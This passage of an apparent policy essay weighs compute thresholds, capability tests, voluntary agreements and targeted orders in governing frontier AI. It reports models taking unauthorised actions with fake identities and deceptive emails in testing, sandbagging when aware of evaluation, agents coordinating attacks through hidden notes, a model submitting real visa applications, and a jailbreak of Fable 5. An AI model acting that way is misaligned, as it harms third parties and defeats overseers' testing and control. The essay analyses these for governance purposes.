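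The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, was among the experts who supported revising it. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change, and in September *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force. Like the German cattle tariff, a higher threshold could favour particular producers without naming them.

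### Capable models below the threshold

Raising the threshold makes sense only if models below it are safe enough to leave alone, and reasoning models have made that harder to assume. These models write out many steps before they answer, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, did better than the larger o1-preview on a mathematics competition exam and was cheaper to run, which shows that a smaller model can outperform a larger one at a task that matters. OpenAI did not publish the compute for either model, so this example does not prove that a compute threshold would have missed o1-mini.

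*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in February 2025 that the EU threshold might miss the real source of such models' capabilities unless regulators read "cumulative" compute very broadly. The Commission adopted a broad reading in its guidelines that July, under which providers should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including any that directly updates its parameters. That covers reinforcement learning, which SB 53 names explicitly.

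Heim and Koessler gave the opposite advice in 2024. They wanted regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the large first stage of training, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. The case for that advice is now much weaker. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering had become relatively more important.

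This second kind, inference compute, is harder to fit into the rule. None of the regimes tabulated in *Beyond Training* covers it. The paper suggests that a capability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. For this reason, Pistillo and Villalobos want thresholds to account for inference. But a developer does not fully control how much inference a customer buys. If one customer lets a model work for a minute and another for a week, the same model could fall below a legal threshold in the first case and above it in the second. A rule could instead use the most inference compute that the developer expects or allows, although that figure would be hard for an outsider to check.

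Better algorithms cause the same problem more slowly, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler distinguish this from evasion because the whole field improves, but both make a fixed threshold less protective. They expected improvements after pre-training to be worth up to 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. On that advice, a government worried about models at 10²⁶ would set its threshold near 10²⁵.

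These changes are one reason Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based triggers. If a developer can combine training, inference and new methods in many ways, any single measurement of the model may soon stop tracking what worries the government. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker goes further and questions whether compute has a stable relationship with risk at all.

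### Disputes over what to count

Even a test as simple as a number of operations needs many smaller decisions about what to include. The Commission's guidelines settle several of them:

| Activity | Does the compute count towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the provider before release | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data | Yes, including data the provider later discards |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
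| Safety evaluations that do not improve the model | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model used to teach a smaller one | No |

The last row is the most contentious. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability, but the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the small model's total. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an earlier model this way. A regulator might then treat a distilled model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP as if it had used up to 2 × 10²⁵, which could put it above the EU threshold. This would cover more of the small models that are highly capable, but also some that had gained little from distillation.

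The rule remains general despite such disputes because the Commission can decide once whether parent models count and apply the answer to every provider. But its guidelines are only its interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

Training thresholds would face a more basic problem if developers no longer needed large, visible clusters of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that these thresholds work only if advanced models require clusters that governments can monitor and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Training spread across many small clusters would be harder for governments to monitor, even if total compute stayed high.

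### Filters, updates and combined tests

Heim and Koessler's main reply to the critics is that regulators should use compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger notification, testing and perhaps temporary precautions. Officials should then use the test results to decide which lasting safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute thresholds and capability thresholds have different functions and cannot replace each other. EU law already uses a crude filter for online platforms, which must assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

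The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, since a harmless model needs only a closer look. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter never sends them on for testing. The EU can correct such a mistake by designating the model, but SB 53 does not provide for this. The argument also gives little support to the stricter treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four of which would ban training above a fixed amount of compute.

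The second reply is to update the threshold regularly, but even supporters of thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include cheaper chips, which let more small developers cross it each year, and evidence that the models it covers are harmless. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that the 10²⁶ threshold will rise so that it continues to affect only a few systems. That would keep the regulator's work manageable, but a model that was dangerous when it crossed the old threshold would still be dangerous after other developers trained larger ones.

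A relative threshold would rise automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much steadier number than under a fixed threshold. But a developer would need to know how much compute its largest rival had used, so a government would have to collect and publish that figure. Older models would also drop out of coverage as the frontier moved, even if they were no less dangerous.

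Lawmakers can also combine compute with other measures. Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability evaluations, to catch the most capable models, and user numbers, to catch the most widely used. These measures become available later than compute, so they work best as additional triggers for regulation. A model might become subject to the rules before training because its planned training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, after training because it showed dangerous capabilities in a test, or after release because it reached a certain number of users.

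Annex XIII of the AI Act already lists most of these measures as criteria for the Commission's decision to designate a particular model. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators to the general test. If it set a published score or number of users above which a model automatically qualified, fewer cases would depend on designation, and a new developer could work out its duties without waiting for the Commission to designate its model.

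## Capability thresholds and model-by-model testing

A capability threshold applies duties to models that can do a specified dangerous task, such as breaking into a bank's computer systems, rather than to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Developers adopted such thresholds before governments did. When Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* in 2024, three companies had published policies built around them, but no regulator had yet used one.

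OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability, whose definition appears in Al Bayan's *ألتمان*, is a typical capability threshold. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at this level. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

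### How capability differs from risk

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A risk threshold for AI could cap how much a model may raise the probability that criminals cause a specified amount of damage.

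That probability also depends on how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and how well their victims defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues therefore think risk thresholds are better in principle, but they consider estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to settle individual cases. They recommend choosing an acceptable level of risk, tracing the ways a model could cause harm, and using the results to help decide which capabilities should trigger safety measures.

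Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups want to shut down a hospital network and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year. That makes 0.05 expected attacks a year. A model that helps skilled attackers work a little faster raises each group's chance to 0.12%, which adds 0.01 expected attacks. A model that can run the whole attack alone raises it to 1%, which adds 0.45. If the government will accept an increase of at most 0.1, the threshold belongs between these two capabilities. If hospitals then improve their defences so that the autonomous model raises the chance only to 0.2%, the increase is 0.05 and the government could relax the threshold.

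In 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without estimating how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict. A company may also accept far more risk from one capability than from another without noticing.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations used in training | What the model can do | Likelihood and severity of harm |
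| When the figure is available | Before training, as an estimate | Once there is a model to test | After estimating how attackers and defenders will behave |
| Main weakness | Only loosely related to danger | Depends on the quality of the test | Estimates are unreliable |
| Recommended use | First filter | Trigger for safety measures | Guide to setting capability thresholds |

### The cost of judging each model

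A capability threshold matches the danger more closely than a compute threshold because it covers a small model that can hack into banks and exempts a huge one that cannot. But a developer can no longer determine its duties before training with a simple compute calculation. Someone has to choose tasks that represent the danger, give the model suitable tools, run the tests and decide whether the results show the capability specified in the rule.

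Governments have few people who can do this testing. The US testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November it had no permanent leader. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 15 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If CAISSI spent its whole budget testing those models, it would have about $670,000 for each. Other agencies test models too, so this is only a rough guide to what the government could spend.

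Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold can also be difficult. OpenAI's definition depends on how well defended a target is, which experts could disagree about. The company paused parts of Astra's development in August because early tests suggested that the model might be Critical, but did not announce its conclusion until September.

A capability rule is therefore worded generally but applied to each model individually, much like Kaplow's standards. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least 30 of 50 specified tasks. An official who records that a model solved 40 has no more choice than an inspector checking a company's revenue, so the rule passes the new-entrant test. If the law instead covers any model that poses "a national security risk", officials could lawfully decide either way on the same results, which comes close to designating models one at a time.

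### What Executive Order 14409 says

The main American attempt at a capability threshold is the classified cyber benchmark that determines which models are "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order contains no number or list of tasks, and it leaves the term undefined, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Officials had until 1 August to define it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

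The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop the benchmark in consultation with White House and Commerce Department officials. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director then makes "such a determination", which in the Federal Register text could mean setting the threshold, deciding each model's status, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it without outside validation.

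Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that get early access. The 30 days therefore end when those partners receive the model, possibly well before the public does. An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*.

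The order's clause against mandatory licensing also covers preclearance and permits, but it does not take away agencies' powers under other laws, such as the export controls the government used against Anthropic's models ten days later. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a small developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not use the order to sue.

### How officials have used the order

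Officials influenced releases before the framework was ready. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

The White House finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Officials presented the final version to a larger group of companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on those meetings.

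| | Text of the order | Framework, according to Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
| Open models | No exemption | Excluded |
| Version to submit | Not specified | Preferably one close to public release |
| Access by the developer's own staff during review | Not specified | Limited, with detailed logs |
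| Who carries out the review | Not specified, though the NSA's director makes the "determination" | Officials from across the administration |

Excluding open models, which anyone can download, is hard to reconcile with a pure capability threshold. Two models that are equally good at breaking into computers are treated differently if only one of them is open. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that the exclusion seems to leave out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. But the developers of those models would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review anyway.

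OpenAI gave the government early access to Astra. Altman confirmed in September that officials had reviewed the model, adding that the process was voluntary "but we of course did it" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*). At the end of that month, Google announced that it was giving the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon (Arab News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Outsiders know little about what these reviews involve. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

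### Whether a secret test can be a general rule

Fuller's King Rex similarly wrote a code of law but kept it secret, and his subjects resented that he decided their cases by rules they could not read.

The NSA's secrecy is easier to excuse because the framework is voluntary, so nobody faces a penalty for failing to guess the threshold. Secrecy also keeps the benchmark from attackers, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges.

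The NSA could publish a description of the ability that concerns it, as OpenAI has done, and keep its test tasks secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to export controls as a comparison, since they have long used public thresholds for encryption and computing hardware while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Until the NSA publishes such a description, the order lacks the stated test that a generic instrument needs.

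The uncertainty matters most for developers outside the meetings. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* warned that companies without a briefing could have difficulty deciding whether to opt in. Nolan reports that companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit them, and that some feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". The order doesn't go that far, since developers may legally refuse, but the government they would be refusing can also restrict their exports and buy their products.

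Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy by arguing that officials don't yet have a reliable safety test to keep secret, and that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what models can do. On this view, the framework is closer to one of Hood's detectors than to a rule. Secrecy is easier to justify when the government only gathers information than when officials also help choose which organisations receive a model first, because early access can be commercially valuable.

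### What capability tests miss

A test's result depends on how testers prompt the model and which tools they let it use. According to OpenAI, Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Testers who left these safeguards on could mistake refusals for inability, whereas someone who stole the model might remove the safeguards. The law can reduce this problem by specifying test conditions, such as turning safeguards off and giving every model the same tools and number of attempts.

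Testing models under realistic conditions can be dangerous. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access and turned off key classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan. The models created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. These counts don't measure how much the setup contributed. The Institute is now adding network controls and real-time monitoring.

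A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. This problem makes failures much less reliable as evidence than passes. A model that breaks into a hardened browser has proved that it can, even if it knew it was being tested, while a model that fails may have been holding back. Test results are therefore a better reason to impose duties than to lift them, which weakens the case for accepting benchmark results in the EU's rebuttal procedure.

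Benchmarks also become outdated as models improve. If every new model can exploit all the known flaws included in a test, the test no longer helps officials rule out more dangerous abilities. During its tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and combined them, so officials would learn little about a model like it from a perfect score on known flaws. The NSA can replace the tasks in a secret benchmark without giving developers a chance to train on them, but it could also move the threshold without outsiders noticing. A public threshold that describes an ability, such as breaking into well-defended systems unaided, would need fewer changes than one based on a score.

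A better benchmark doesn't help if the danger appears before the test is run. The framework encourages companies to submit models close to release, but they may use those models internally long before then. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers traced the breach of the AI company Hugging Face, disclosed in July, to early May. During security tests of an unreleased model, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and later shared partial attacks and divided up the work. A government review just before release would have come too late to prevent this.

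OpenAI's decision to pause work on Astra in August suggests that earlier testing helps, but it may still miss problems. According to Min (2026), in *오픈AI 차세대 모델 아스트라, 美 정부 ‘사전 위험 검증’ 첫 시험대*, OpenAI stopped using an internal model after finding abnormal behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed, and then built a system to monitor models throughout a task. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that American agencies have since issued for incidents during training and evaluation. These include shutting down unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government.

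Capability tests also don't measure whether a model stays within its instructions. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). A cyber benchmark can show that a model is able to break into a computer, but officials would need a different test to find out whether it does so without permission.

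### Compute first, capability second

Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter, in which case the capabilities a model shows in testing can determine what its developer must do next. Koessler and colleagues also recommend this approach. For example, a developer planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would notify the regulator and protect the model from theft during training. Officials would then test the model. If it could not do any of the specified dangerous tasks, the developer might only have to repeat the tests after major changes. Otherwise, the developer would have to restrict access or delay release until its safeguards were good enough.

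This design saves officials from testing every model on the market. It also gives developers notice, since they can tell from their training plans that a test is coming, even if they can't predict the result. The precautions during training partly address the timing problem. De Mooy proposes a similar arrangement for the executive order, with a public compute or capability screen followed by classified tests.

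A compute threshold would still miss small but dangerous models. Lowering it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would catch more of them, but would roughly double the number of models to test, based on Kumar and Manning's forecasts for 2028. Letting officials designate models below the threshold, as the European Commission can, would require fewer tests but would depend on officials' decisions case by case.

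The Federation of American Scientists wants outside experts to help with the testing. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres would not be independent of the government, however, because the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them.

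Even with reliable tests, the law has to determine what happens to a model that crosses the capability threshold. If it sets the same safeguards for every such model, developers know in advance what crossing it will require, and the rule stays generic. If officials instead negotiate safeguards with each developer after seeing the test results, they are making bilateral agreements under a general law.

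## Agreements with developers and orders to single companies

Officials can make an agreement with a single developer or issue it an order. The developer has to consent to an agreement and can often withdraw later. It must follow an order even without consenting, but officials need a law that lets them issue one. The US government has used both with frontier developers. It obtained its first voluntary commitments from them in 2023, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two new models without a licence.

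### Four sets of promises

None of the four main sets of agreements came with a stated penalty, and outsiders can check only some of the promises.

| Agreement | Signatories | Main promises | Penalty for breach | Known compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models before release, protect model weights, label AI-generated content | None | Uneven, judging by what companies disclosed |
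| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, 20 later | Publish a safety framework, and hold back models that are too risky | None | 12 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025 |
| Testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic were first | Give government testers access to new models before and after release | None announced | Tests took place, but few results are public |
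| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | None | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |

In 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI became the first seven companies to sign commitments on safety, security and trust (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Officials recruited eight more companies that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023) and Apple ten months later (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). The commitments never covered xAI, which Elon Musk launched in the same month as the first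 signing. A compute threshold would have covered the company automatically once it trained a model as large as Grok 3.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies. The average company earned about half the available points, and 11 scored nothing for protecting their model weights, the learned values that a thief would need to run the model. Because the researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, a company that kept its excellent security secret would also have scored nothing.

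The British and South Korean governments obtained the Seoul commitments, whose signatories included Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. Each company promised to publish a framework by February 2025 that defined the risks it considered intolerable. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted the 12 in the table. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own limits. This second promise is much harder to check because each company sets its limits and judges whether a model exceeds them.

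The testing agreements are closer to true bilateral agreements, because each is with one company. The US AI Safety Institute made the first two in 2024. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now CAISSI. In 2025 its testers discovered two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day.

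The White House Accord is one page long. An analysis on the legal news site Mondaq notes that the accord does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, how auditors should test, or whether anyone will see their reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no agency supervises it. The text describes what "every company" developing frontier models should do, although only the signatories made commitments. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the controls do not appear to apply to the wider industry.

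Officials and the signatories added deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Outsiders can check whether companies meet these deadlines, though a company could meet the first by hiring an auditor who sees very little. Before the Accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups warned Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

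### How a promise can become enforceable

A company that breaks a voluntary promise can still face legal action if it made the promise in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general American law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Suppose a developer advertises that an independent auditor checks all its models, and then releases one without an audit. The developer had no duty to hire an auditor, but its advertisement is now false. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, but not that the developer meant to deceive anyone.

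The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It typically negotiates a consent order, in which the company accepts specific duties, often for 20 years, and faces penalties if it breaks them. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order after the FTC accused it of misleading users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. A company's own promise can therefore lead to a binding order that applies only to that company.

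Safe Harbor, a set of European privacy principles, is also a precedent for voluntary schemes that companies join through the government. From 2000, American companies could certify to the Commerce Department that they followed the principles. Joining was optional, but the FTC took action against companies that falsely claimed to belong.

The AI agreements would be harder to enforce this way. Customers may never have heard of a promise made at the White House, so the FTC would have a better case if the company had repeated it in its marketing. It is also hard to prove that a company's controls are not "robust", and a company that only said it would aim to do something may not have said anything false. Relying on consumer law also gives companies a reason to promise less. California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and forbids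 them to make materially false statements about following them, so they cannot escape liability by staying silent.

The ban on unfair practices applies even if a company has made no promise. The FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to secure their customers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. It could try a similar argument against a developer that tested a dangerous model carelessly. But it would have to show substantial harm to consumers, and the people harmed by a test that got out of control might not be the developer's customers.

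### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC is now investigating whether AI companies have broken this law. The inquiry became public on 30 September 2026, when *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) named its first known subjects. METR was included because OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to analyse incidents involving their AI agents. A senior FTC official described the inquiry as industry-wide.

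On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, which an FTC spokesperson confirmed, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, so investigators will be able to compare what the companies advertised with what they did. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as first reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC did not name them.

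By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry may still affect how Anthropic behaves. The company filed for a public share sale on the day of the testimony demand, and it warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

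The law behind the inquiry is generic, since it applies to almost any business, but officials chose which companies to investigate first. Both developers had admitted to incidents, which gave officials a reason to start with them. A developer that never disclosed similar incidents might escape attention, though the FTC could prevent this by asking every developer the same questions. Investigating METR could also make companies warier of letting outsiders examine their failures, as the Accord asks them to do.

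States can bring similar cases under their own laws. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it violated consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The lawsuit concerns harm to minors who use ChatGPT, not the safety of frontier models.

### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defending their own and others' software.

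Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that officials learned of it through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

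Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. Its technical staff met Commerce officials three days later. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing trusted organisations on a list to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

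The first letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It cited legal powers over new technology that matters to national security and over exports that foreign military intelligence might use. NDTV Profit reports that officials later cited the jailbreak. The government has not published the evidence behind its decision.

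Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the seriousness of the jailbreak. The company says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. It also says the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested eight other models and found that all could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Five were its own older or smaller models, two were OpenAI's and one was Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI.

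Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in these results. According to Mayer Brown's analysis in Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, public reports described a worse problem, a bypass that gave users access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. The government could settle the disagreement by releasing its evidence, or a summary if the details are still dangerous.

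To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also made several commitments. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, describes them as a trade, in which Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own account is more detailed:

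- early government access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- prompt reports to the government about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The order therefore ended in something close to a bilateral agreement. Thompson and Verdier allowed for a founder that threatens sanctions instead of offering payments, and the Commerce Department was in that position here. The order did not produce all of the commitments, since some continued earlier work, but the company was negotiating while its two newest models were offline.

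### The request to OpenAI

On the same day as the second Lutnick letter, OpenAI began restricting GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company had shown officials what its new models could do, and it gave them the names of the partners who received the models first. It called the restriction a short-term step and cautioned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

Nobody had ordered OpenAI to do this, but it had just watched the government take a rival's newest models off the market and had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. An order to one company can make requests to others more effective. Requests are convenient for a government because officials don't need a legal basis to make them, but they leave the other companies with no order to challenge in court.

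Officials treated the two companies differently, perhaps because Fable 5 was already in use when they heard about the jailbreak, whereas OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 and could limit it without cutting anyone off. The difference could also reflect worse relations with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had designated a supply chain risk in March. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about powerful cyber models in general, but it does not explain why Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties.

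### Speed and fit

The June order came three days after the launch and took effect immediately. A general rule could hardly have taken effect as quickly. Officials took two months to write even the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, and the Accord's signatories will have had three months to hire an auditor.

But the order was poorly matched to the problem. The jailbreak was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to chosen partners. The order restricted access by nationality, although an American criminal could have used the same technique. Because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, American companies that used Mythos 5 to defend their software lost access to it for two weeks.

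Export controls are partly to blame. They are meant for things that cross a border, but Reddie points out that the models stay on servers in the United States while people elsewhere use them remotely. The Commerce Department had advised for years that such remote access to software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Officials seem to have used export law because it was the quickest power available, and then had to work within its categories.

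The new classifier was much better targeted than the crude measure officials had quickly adopted at first. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report and leaves most other uses alone, though it flags more harmless coding requests than the old classifier did. It took the company and the government more than two weeks of work and negotiation.

### Where the government's information comes from

Officials learned about the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon rather than Anthropic, so a targeted measure need not depend on what the developer chooses to report. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service but also develops its own. As a competitor, it has an obvious reason to look for faults and to exaggerate them. The government could check such a report itself because CAISI had technical staff. According to Anthropic, they tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely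 strong.

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, still restricted the model three days after its release. Early testing had informed the government without giving Anthropic any assurance against restrictions, because nobody had agreed beforehand what result would be good enough.

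The government depends much more on the company when a fault appears inside the company's own operations. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website after a practice version failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model submitted one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and its systems were not compromised, but the public did not learn of the first application until five months after it was submitted.

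The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by telling all AI developers to report incidents immediately. It called this a duty but did not specify how compliance would be monitored or any sanctions, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Jay Clayton, who leads the group, said it was considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Without penalties, developers still decide what to report and when. The FTC's demands for documents partly remedy this because companies must answer them, but investigators have to suspect something before they know what to ask for.

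### Rivals and the missing rule

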